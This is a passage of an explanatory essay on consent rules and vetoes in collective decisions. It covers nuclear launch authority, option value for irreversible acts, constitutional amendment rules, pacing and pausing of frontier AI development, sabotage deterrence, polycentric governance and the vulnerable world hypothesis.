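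*President and Bomb* (2018) develops the 2017 proposal. The proposal is meant partly to make a president consult others and partly to protect the president's authority, since officers who doubted an order's legality might otherwise disobey it without clear legal backing. At the 2017 hearing, General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, said he would decline to proceed if he had a legal question about an order, but when asked what would happen next, he replied, "I don't know."

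The president appoints both cabinet members and could try to overcome a veto by replacing the one who refused. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, but the third official in line carried out the order the same evening. Betts and Waxman reply that even a delay would help, because the cabinet could use the time to begin removing an irrational president under the 25th Amendment.

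A bill by Representative Scott Peters would require only the defense secretary to certify that a first strike is valid and legal. In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, Peters (2026) accepts a trade-off between speed and restraint but argues that the burden is small because the secretary will almost certainly be reachable in a crisis.

Senator Edward Markey and six other senators introduced the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* to give Congress the power of consent, and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a matching bill in the House. According to a summary on Congress Docket's page for the House bill (2025), it would prohibit spending federal money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. A weaker bill that Representative Elissa Slotkin introduced in 2022, *H.R. 8902*, would have required the defense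 secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war, which might have started a debate but would not have given anyone a veto.

Congress is much more independent of the president than the cabinet is, but it is much slower, and its members cannot easily discuss a secret attack plan. A designer can therefore give the second key to people who can act quickly but are likely to defer to the president, or to people who are independent but may act too late.

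### Speed, deterrence and missing officials

Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist, rejects both approaches in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations* (2019). She argues that delay would make American threats less credible. If Congress failed to approve a strike in time, or was too divided to approve one, enemies might take advantage. Allies that rely on American protection might then want nuclear weapons of their own. She recommends training presidents better and having officials discuss possible scenarios with Congress in peacetime.

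Her objection is strongest for retaliation, but these proposals leave the president free to retaliate. For a first strike, the strength of her objection depends on how much deterrence relies on the threat to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has never ruled out doing so, partly because it once feared that Soviet conventional forces were stronger than NATO's. If a conventional response would usually be adequate, wrongly blocking a first strike does relatively little harm, while wrongly allowing one could start a nuclear war. β would then be high, which favours a second key.

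Betts and Waxman acknowledge one difficult case, in which an enemy is about to launch and a quick first strike might reduce the damage. They think it is too hard to tell in a crisis whether the enemy is preparing to attack or to defend itself, and would rather improve the ability to strike with conventional weapons.

The official who holds the second key may also be unreachable. Betts and Waxman note that officials have been hard to reach in past exercises and false alarms, so their plan provides for alternates. In January 2024, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin was in hospital for three days before the White House learned of it, and his deputy had taken over some of his duties. This shows why alternates are necessary and how confusion could arise about who holds the second key. The alternate should step in only when the official is unavailable, because if the president could also turn to an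 alternate after a refusal, approval from either one would be enough.

Another reply is that a second key already exists in practice. War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* argues that informal restraints are the most effective, and that the armed forces would probably resist an order for a nuclear attack in peacetime without warning. In Nixon's last months in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Pentagon to contact him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out any unexpected nuclear order. Blair (2020) recounts this in *Loose Cannons* but asks who was really in command. Such an informal veto depends on who happens to be in office and is weaker in a crisis, when a nuclear order would seem less strange.

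None of the proposals does much to prevent a launch on a false warning. Betts and Waxman say that requiring more signatures would reduce the danger from faulty sensors, but they exempt responses to an attack, and a false warning looks like an attack. Peters's bill has a similar exception. Neither proposal would therefore require a second key when time is shortest and the evidence may be wrong.

More time to decide would help. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) published a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral, to give presidents an option between launching at once and doing nothing. During an attack warning, a president could decide on a response that would come later. This makes sense if enough submarines would survive to retaliate. Feaver thinks the best reforms give the president and advisers more time without making the weapons unusable.

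### The position in late 2026

As of November 2026, the US president still needs nobody's consent to use nuclear weapons. The war with Iran, which began in February, has made the issue more urgent. On 7 April President Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran met his demands. Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, who both worked on national security in the Clinton White House, responded with *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). They want a law requiring the president to consult congressional leaders, or get Congress's approval, before a first strike.

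None of the bills has become law. As of June 2026, the House had taken no further action on its version of the Markey–Lieu bill since referring it to two committees in January 2025. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

Congress may also struggle to enforce a limit on the president, as recent votes on the Iran war show. In June both chambers passed a resolution directing him to end hostilities. Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* reports that he ignored it. Such resolutions do not need the president's signature, but CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* notes that administrations of both parties have denied they are binding. Similar resolutions failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50 in September and 48 to 51 in November.

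Democrats will control the Senate from January, but a law requiring a second key would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Constitution lets Congress impose that requirement. The president could impose it by executive order, but that president or a later one could revoke the order.

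## Stricter consent for irreversible actions

Reformers want a second official to approve a nuclear first strike, but not every military order, because nobody can recall a missile. The same idea could be a general compromise between veto rights and initiative rights. An ordinary majority would be enough for actions the group could later undo, while irreversible actions would need wider consent, such as two thirds or three quarters. An ordinary majority could also undo an earlier action, so correcting a mistake would need no wider consent than making it did.

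In a body of nine, the rule might require five approvals for a reversible act and seven for an irreversible one. Three correct actors could then stop an irreversible mistake, and five could still guarantee a good reversible project. Only good irreversible projects would be harder to guarantee, because they would need seven correct actors instead of five.

An act is reversible to the extent that the group can recover its earlier options soon and easily enough to avoid most of the harm. A parliament can repeal a bad tax after a year, but businesses that closed in the meantime may not reopen.

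### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work Claude Henry published the same year explained why irreversibility matters in decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Once the land is built on, the wilderness can't be restored, but an owner who waits can still build next year. If people may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has a value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

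Suppose an act will either gain 1 or lose 1, and succeeds with probability p. Waiting reveals which it will be, but costs 10% of the gain. The two choices are worth:

- act now: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1;
- wait, and act only if the news is good: 0.9p.

Acting now is better than waiting only if 2p − 1 > 0.9p, which means p must be above 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If waiting were impossible, acting would be worthwhile whenever p was above 0.5. At p = 0.7, acting now is worth 0.4 on average, but waiting is worth 0.63.

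The result depends on how much the group learns. If the delay produces no answer, the group has to decide on the old odds, with the gain already reduced:

| Chance that waiting reveals the answer | Probability of success needed to act now |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.67 |
| 0% | 0.50 |

The result also depends on how well the group can undo a mistake. Suppose it can reverse a bad act with a total loss of r instead of 1. Acting now is then worth p − r(1 − p), which beats waiting until the answer is certain if p is above r/(0.1 + r). When r is 0.5, the chance of success must be above 0.83 for acting now to be better, and when r is 0.1, it must be above 0.5. When r is 0.01, acting now is better even if the chance of success is one in ten.

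### From delay to vetoes

None of this requires more vetoes, because a dictator with good judgment would also wait, and so would a simple majority that understood the calculation. To justify wider consent, we need a reason to think the usual decision-makers will act too soon or judge badly.

One reason is that an irreversible mistake lasts longer. Take the five members who judge rightly 80% of the time, and suppose that half the proposals are good. If a bad project that the group can repeal loses as much as a good one gains, the best rule is a simple majority. If the group can't repeal the bad project and the harm is twenty times as large, β rises from 1 to 20 and the best rule becomes four approvals, which is still short of unanimity.

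Another reason for stricter consent is that later majorities cannot undo an irreversible act, whereas people who lose an ordinary vote can try again after the next election. Those later majorities will include people who are now too young to vote or not yet born. Today's dissenters represent them imperfectly, but giving dissenters more weight makes it harder for a temporary majority to take away everyone's options.

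Vetoes can also make waiting worse than acting at once. Suppose the evidence arrives and shows that an act is good, but each of five members consents only 90% of the time, perhaps because some are holding out for payment. All five consent 59% of the time. If p was 0.8 at the start, acting at once was worth 0.60, and waiting followed by an accurate decision was worth 0.72. Waiting followed by a vote that must be unanimous is worth only 0.43.

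A power to delay fits the argument better than a power to block, because it gives everybody time to learn without giving any holdout a permanent veto. Britain's House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills for about a year, after which the House of Commons can pass them without its consent.

### Amendments, repeated votes and sunset clauses

Constitutions already grade consent in roughly this way. An amendment to the United States Constitution normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. The rule lets few changes through, but it is not clear that those are the good ones. It allowed the prohibition of alcohol in 1919, and repealing it in 1933 required the same large majorities. Under the compromise described here, a simple majority could have repealed it sooner.

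Donald Lutz, a political scientist, found in 1994 that constitutions with harder amendment procedures had fewer amendments. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton questioned this in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), finding that a country's past habit of amending its constitution predicted later amendments better than the formal difficulty of the rule. Both studies counted amendments without measuring whether the failed ones would have done harm, so the evidence that hard rules prevent bad changes in particular is thin.

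A supermajority of seats can also come from a much smaller majority of votes. In 2010 the Hungarian party Fidesz and its ally won more than two thirds of the seats with about 53% of the vote. The next year they passed a new constitution without the opposition's support.

Some countries require consent twice. In Sweden, two successive parliaments have to pass a constitutional change, each by a simple majority, with an election in between. This gives voters time to learn and a chance to replace their representatives, without giving any minority a veto. Denmark adds a referendum. In 1939 about 92% of those voting voted to abolish the upper house, but they made up only 44.5% of the electorate, short of the required 45%. A similar reform passed in 1953 and the Danes have kept it ever since, so the threshold delayed the change by fourteen years.

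A sunset clause instead makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. The philosopher William MacAskill recommends such clauses in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), because advanced AI might be able to enforce a commitment indefinitely. He suggests that major new laws and institutions should have to be reauthorized after a period such as twenty years. The period could also be measured in computation, in case a society does a century's thinking in a year. Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution and law expire after nineteen years.

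MacAskill's best example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. According to Forethought, the interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

But a measure with an end date may still become permanent. In 2001 Congress gave sixteen of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act an end date, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. A sunset clause also changes the default, so that a measure ends unless it is renewed. This matters most when renewal needs unanimity, as with the EU's sanctions on Russia, because a single member state can block it.

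### Four hard cases

Extinction seems clearly irreversible, and American law treats it that way. A federal project that would wipe out a protected species needs an exemption from at least five members of a seven-member committee. Congress created the committee in 1978, after the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish called the snail darter. The committee unanimously refused to exempt the dam, but Congress then exempted it in an ordinary spending bill.

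The fish survived in other rivers, and some biologists now doubt that it was ever a separate species. People can therefore be wrong about whether an act is irreversible as well as about whether it is good. Most species disappear without any such decision. Thousands of landowners each clear a field that could grow back, so a rule applied to one act at a time would never require wider consent.

A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a population even if it does harm. In 2018 researchers in London used one to wipe out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within eleven generations. A drive released in one country could spread across the continent, and a second drive might stop it without restoring the original insects. This is a strong reason to require regional consent. But malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly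 young children, and those deaths are irreversible too. Researchers are also designing drives that die out after a few generations. If these work, a country could run a trial that it can stop, which would reduce the risk more than requiring one more party's consent.

Publishing a dangerous finding is irreversible, while withholding it leaves the option to publish later. In 2011 an American advisory board recommended that two teams leave out details of how they had made bird flu spread between ferrets. After seeing revised papers in March 2012, it approved one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. A rule requiring two-thirds approval would just have allowed the second paper, and one requiring three-quarters would have blocked it. Either rule works only until another laboratory makes the same discovery, because that laboratory could publish without asking.

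Settling distant space may be the strongest case for waiting. Nobody could recall a fleet travelling close to the speed of light, and the first claims could determine who owns most of the resources that anyone will ever use. Waiting would also sacrifice very little. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of it beyond our reach each year, so a century's delay would lose about one part in fifty million.

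One actor could travel beyond the solar system, or claim resources there, before others have agreed. To prevent this, Forethought suggests a clause in new space laws that would require international agreement first. Restrictions inside the solar system could wait until they become relevant, for instance once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A government might accept such a clause now because it expects the clause not to restrict it for decades.

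### Irreversible delay and disputed categories

As the malaria example shows, refusing to act can also be irreversible. The result then depends on which choice the group calls irreversible. A country that limits a pollutant can lift the limit if the pollutant proves harmless, but if it waits and the ecosystem collapses, it can't undo the damage. Here the value of keeping options open favours acting. But the limit may also cause a permanent loss, such as a factory that nobody can convert to another use. When both acting and waiting could cause permanent losses, the group has to compare them, which it wouldn't do under a rule that protects only the status quo.

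Someone also has to decide whether a proposal is reversible. A simple majority with that power can avoid the stricter rule by calling any proposal reversible, as Congress in effect did with the dam, while a minority with it can gain a veto over any proposal by calling it irreversible.

The United Nations faced this problem from the start. Vetoes in the Security Council do not apply to procedural matters, but in 1945 the great powers declared that a permanent member could also veto a decision to treat a matter as procedural. The Soviet Union used this "double veto" in 1946 and 1948, first vetoing the decision to treat the matter as procedural and then vetoing the measure itself. An independent court or panel would probably do better, especially with a list of categories written in advance, but it would then hold much of the power that the rule was supposed to spread.

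### Consent before superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Building it could be irreversible in at least two ways. People might lose control of it, or whoever controlled it might gain power that nobody else could challenge. On 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), the non-profit Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement on superintelligence. It asks for a prohibition on development until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

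More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, but they interpreted it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a requirement for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

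Taken literally, the statement is a consent rule, but it does not define a broad consensus numerically. If "broad" means nine experts in ten, just over a tenth of them hold a joint veto. Public opinion is easier to measure. In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, though a campaigning organization chose the questions.

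The conditions make the statement an argument for waiting to learn. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a bill American lawmakers introduced in September 2026 would go further and ban superintelligence permanently. Option value can't justify a ban that would stay in place regardless of what anyone learned. The difference is smaller in practice, because a later Congress could repeal the ban by an ordinary vote.

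MacAskill proposed something shorter in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which Forethought published in January 2026. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up its own development and most other research. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would declare when it had begun. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for a month after that declaration. During the month, governments would draft treaties on new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital minds and limits on AI itself. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused and let others verify that they had.

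Under this plan, the other countries would have a voice but no veto. MacAskill expects the United States to keep the final say because he thinks giving away more would be politically impossible. He also admits that a month could be too long if the leading country were only a few months ahead. A month is little time to write so many treaties, but the date would give people a target to prepare for, and the delegates could agree to extend the pause.

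### Calls from inside the companies

By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement for employees of frontier AI companies. In a copy of the list of signatories, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counts 267 of them as anonymous. Company leaders followed, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, cooperation between industry and democratic governments on the pace of AI, and coordination with China. In November he added five principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants companies to slow down enough to proceed safely.

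One of his principles concerns delay and another concerns consent. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he wants a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which the regulator could extend, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successor. He also wants authorities to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses unacceptable risks. That would give one public body a veto over every developer in the country, rather than giving each developer a veto over the others.

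Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. How much either would help depends on what researchers can learn during the waits. If a serious test of a model takes three months, a two-week wait holds up development nearly as much per day as a longer one, but researchers learn little from it.

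OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with new safeguards before it crosses each threshold. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* also reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, and that the company said this put it at a competitive disadvantage.

### Why one developer's restraint is not a veto

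Under the first version of its safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a weaker, conditional promise. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, but only for as long as it believes the lead lasts. It will also delay such a model if all its close competitors can show strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

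The company argued that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged less flattering reasons: its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

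Restraint is a weakest-link good: it fails if any developer goes ahead, and one developer's refusal doesn't stop the others. Suppose five developers each independently have an 80% chance of holding back from a dangerous model. The chance that all five hold back is 33%. If one of them makes an unbreakable promise to hold back, the chance rises only to 41%. If that developer could also veto the others, it would rise to 100%.

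The argument is sound within limits, but it is also convenient, because every developer can use it to justify continuing. If all five want to stop and each is waiting for the others, the obvious remedy is an assurance contract. Anthropic's new policy contains part of one, committing the company to match competitors' safety measures but not to pause if they pause. A leader far ahead can also delay the whole field for as long as its lead lasts. Amodei believes that setting an example works too. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the same practices.

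### A veto by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it brought the rival close to dominance, because that would threaten their survival. They could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and go on to bomb data centres. If every major power expected this, none would try for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power able to carry out such attacks would in effect hold a veto over superintelligence, although no treaty would grant it.

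The threat is weaker than the nuclear threat it is modelled on. A nuclear launch is easy to see, but progress towards superintelligence may consist of better algorithms inside an ordinary-looking building. With no obvious point at which to attack, one side may strike a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. Sabotage may also delay a project by only months, because engineers can rebuild a data centre and may have copies of the AI model elsewhere. And an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start the kind of war the threat was supposed to prevent.

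Forethought is more optimistic about detection and expects each side's spies to notice if the other speeds up. If it is right, the threat of sabotage might at least bring both sides to negotiate. But a state that can sabotage a reckless project can also sabotage a careful one, or demand a share of the proceeds for leaving it alone.

### What wide consent could cost

The case against requiring broad consent starts with the benefits lost by waiting. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, so that a year's delay would lead to six million more deaths. Even counting only people alive now, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Large benefits alone are therefore a weak argument against a short delay that reduces this risk, but a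 much stronger one against a veto that could last for decades.

The more serious objection is that consent rules bind only those who accept them. A protester told AFP in November (*«Stop The AI Race»*, carried by Enikos) that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. He concluded that the world needs a treaty. Amodei starts from similar premises but concludes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

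An invented example shows where they part. Suppose superintelligence would end in catastrophe 5% of the time if a careful developer built it now, 15% if a careless one did, and 2% if everyone waited under a treaty. If the careful developer stops and the treaty fails, the careless one takes over. With a probability t of getting the treaty, stopping is safer if

0.02t + 0.15(1 − t) < 0.05

which requires t to be above 0.77. If the careful developer's own risk were 12%, a probability of 0.23 would be enough.

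In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) disagrees with Amodei on both numbers. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China will last, so domestic rules cannot be enough. He would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. A failed treaty would then do less harm than in the example, because the careful developer could start again before losing its whole lead.

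An agreement might also need consent from only two governments at first, rather than from every country. Forethought argues that the leaders of both the United States and China have reason to fear an economy that doubles every six months, since it could upset the order that keeps them in power. Each could begin with a limited pledge, such as a cap on new power stations, and continue only while the other did the same.

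## Letting each jurisdiction act for itself

Even an agreement between two governments leaves each dependent on the other. A polycentric order avoids this by having many centres of decision, each free to act in its own domain without a veto from the others. A city that wants a new kind of school can open one while its neighbours carry on as before. In effect, each centre has an initiative right limited to its own territory or members.

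Allen (2013) distinguishes a polycentric order from a decentralized one, in which a central government delegates some of its authority and can presumably take it back.

### From city government to the archipelago

In 1961 the American social scientists Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren used the word "polycentric" to describe metropolitan areas such as Los Angeles. Many reformers saw a region with dozens of overlapping cities and districts as "organized chaos" and wanted to merge them into one government. Ostrom and colleagues replied that independent governments could compete, sign contracts and settle disputes well enough to work as a system, but that whether they did so in a given region was a question for research. They thought competition suited only services whose effects stay within the providing government's borders.

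In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman contrasted two responses open to dissatisfied members, leaving ("exit") and trying to change things from within ("voice"). Easy exit can weaken voice. When lorries began to compete with Nigeria's railways, the customers most likely to complain switched to lorries, and the state-funded railways had little reason to improve.

The philosopher Robert Nozick made exit the basis of a society in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ too much for any one community to be best for all of them. He proposed a framework in which anyone may found a community, join one that will accept them, or leave. A community could even ban private property among its members, because they would have chosen to live there.

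The political theorist Chandran Kukathas extended this tolerance to groups that reject liberal values. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argued that outsiders should leave such groups alone as long as members are free to leave, even if leaving is hard. He opposed giving any central authority the power to enforce its idea of justice within these groups.

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) imagined a world of islands where people with similar values live together. He came up with the islands for a role-playing game and later learned that the idea was much the same as Nozick's framework. He says more than Nozick about the central government, which stops islands from attacking each other, deals with spillovers such as pollution, and makes sure children know they can leave.

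### One success among many attempts

If 100 jurisdictions vote on a project by simple majority, it takes 51 correct actors to guarantee that a good project goes ahead. If each jurisdiction can act for itself, one correct actor is enough to get the project started. The others can then copy it, and people elsewhere can move to the first jurisdiction.

Copying a project takes less judgment than approving it in advance. A government that would have voted against an untried project can change its mind after seeing the results, and it doesn't need accurate moral views if it likes them. Massachusetts introduced near-universal health insurance in 2006, thirteen years after President Clinton proposed his national plan. The state needed federal money but not the approval of other states. The share of residents without insurance fell from about one in ten to about one in twenty, and Congress used the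 law as a model for its own reform in 2010.

Bad policies spread the same way. Indiana passed the first American compulsory sterilization law in 1907, and about thirty other states followed. Copying also works less well when people disagree about values, because those who reject the aim of a project won't be impressed that it succeeded.

Suppose 100 jurisdictions each try something different, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

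1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

This assumes the attempts are independent. If the jurisdictions form ten groups and every member of a group tries the same thing, there are only ten independent attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 40%.

Now suppose that each attempt also has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that reaches everyone. All 100 pass safely with a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% per attempt, the figure is 90%. The next table combines the two calculations, treating success and catastrophe as separate possible outcomes of an attempt:

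| Attempts | At least one succeeds | Success without catastrophe, at 1% risk each | Success without catastrophe, at 0.1% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 40% |
| 35 | 83% | 59% | 81% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 36% | 90% |

At a 1% risk, the best number of attempts is 35, and 100 attempts are slightly worse than 10. At a 0.1% risk, 100 attempts are much better than 35. More freedom to experiment is therefore valuable when failures stay local, but it can be disastrous if they spread.

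### Contracts and smog in Los Angeles

When Lakewood, in Los Angeles County, incorporated in 1954, it bought most of its services from the county instead of creating its own departments. Other new cities did the same, and the arrangement became known as the Lakewood Plan. A city could buy policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, at a stated price. It could also produce a service itself, hire a private company or contract with a neighbouring city. Ostrom and colleagues argued that the growing number of suppliers put pressure on all of them to be efficient and responsive.

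A city could decide on its own how many patrol cars to have, but it could not clean its air alone. Much of Pasadena's severe smog, for example, came from outside its borders. The region therefore set up county air pollution districts, and when the counties proved too small, the state took on a larger role.

California set the country's first limits on car exhaust in 1966. Congress later barred other states from writing their own standards but let California apply for permission to keep stricter ones. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's rules, and more than a dozen have. Peak ozone levels in the Los Angeles area have fallen by more than half since the 1950s, though federal rules and better engines also contributed.

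California's freedom was decentralized in Allen's sense, because it depended on federal permission. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked three such permissions, including one for a rule that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and California sued.

Even the services that stayed inside city borders affected people outside them. The political scientist Gary Miller argued in 1981 that many of the new cities existed mainly so that wealthier residents and landowners could avoid paying for services to poorer neighbours. The City of Industry, which incorporated in 1957, consists largely of factories and warehouses and has only a few hundred residents. A city like this can keep its taxes low while its workers live and send their children to school elsewhere.

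In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) acknowledged that the 1961 essay had seriously neglected the common rules under which independent governments operate. He listed three conditions for efficiency: governments must match the scale of the effects they manage, cooperate where all of them gain, and have some way to resolve conflicts. Los Angeles met these conditions much better for policing than for smog.

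### Who can leave

Governments that let their citizens leave can still refuse to admit foreigners, so the right to leave is worth little to someone with nowhere to go. Fewer than 4% of the world's people live outside the country where they were born. Many of the rest are happy where they are, but others cannot afford to move or cannot find a country that will admit them.

Leaving with one's territory is harder still. In the late 1990s, campaigners wanted the San Fernando Valley to secede from the city of Los Angeles, whose council could veto its departure. They lobbied the state legislature to remove this veto and, in exchange, accepted a requirement for majorities in both the valley and the whole city (Oakerson and Svorny 2005). In 2002 a narrow majority in the valley voted to leave, but about two thirds of voters across the city voted against. The city had a real interest in the outcome,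 since a departing district takes its tax revenue with it.

People may also stay in a group they dislike because it is large. Constantin (2014), in *exit voice and empire*, argues that when one group is dominant, moving it slightly towards your views is often more useful than starting a new one. Shared laws, languages and measurements are valuable because so many people use them. The internet makes it easy to start a new community, but Grimmelmann (2025), in *Cyber-Libertarian Exit*, finds that online communities above a moderate size tend to develop a bureaucracy to moderate content. People who leave a community to escape its authority may therefore soon be subject to another.

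Children do not choose their community, and what it teaches them affects whether they can leave later. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The ruling protected the community's way of life but left the children less prepared for any other. Nozick thought children should somehow learn about the alternatives, but he recognized that some communities would object.

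If digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers) are possible, they could be in a worse position. Whoever controlled the hardware could decide whether they learned of other places, whether they could move and how many copies of them existed. A jurisdiction could create and mistreat billions of them without harming anyone outside its borders, so a rule against cross-border harm would not protect them.

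Even people who can leave a jurisdiction may be affected by what other jurisdictions do to attract them. Countries compete for companies by cutting taxes, and the average corporate tax rate fell from about 40% in 1980 to less than 25% in the early 2020s. Some of these cuts may have been good policy, but each country also had a reason to cut its rate further than it would have if the others had not cut theirs. More than 130 countries responded in 2021 by agreeing in principle to a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals.

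A common authority could set minimum standards and protect the right to leave, but it could also be captured and used to prevent exit. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, the United States government forced officials and citizens of free states to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Yet letting each state decide for itself would have kept millions of people enslaved. Slavery ended across the country only through war and a constitutional ban in 1865.

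### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Local freedom becomes more dangerous as one person or state becomes able to do more harm. Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, perhaps by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept such a simple method secret for long, and glass, metal and batteries are easy to get. Even if nearly everyone had refused to make such a weapon, a few people would have destroyed cities.

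Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

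- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes;
- the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially those involving national security;
- people and states have diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population, or halving the world's economic output for more than a decade.

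Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the destructive minority, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He suggests that persuading half of them to change their minds might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require, and if the number is very small, 4,000 are as dangerous as 8,000.

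In such a world, a country with excellent police could still suffer because a distant country had bad police. A dangerous technology might also give states a strong incentive to strike first. Better policing at home would not solve that problem, because the states themselves would be the attackers.

Bostrom's preferred first step is to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against. Where no protection is possible, he thinks a general solution would require effective global governance and much more intensive policing. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag that records them continuously, and computers alert officials to suspicious activity.

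Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He leaves most of the dangers of surveillance and world government for others to weigh. The astronomer Milan Cirkovic replies that preventing totalitarianism deserves extra priority, partly because wider surveillance and policing could radicalize more people. These measures might then enlarge the destructive minority they were meant to control.

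### Settlements among the stars

Moving people to other planets would protect humanity from some disasters, since an asteroid that hits Earth cannot also hit a settlement around another star. But Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that it could make others more likely. Messages between stars take years, so distant settlements would probably become independent, and any one of them might be able to destroy far more than itself.

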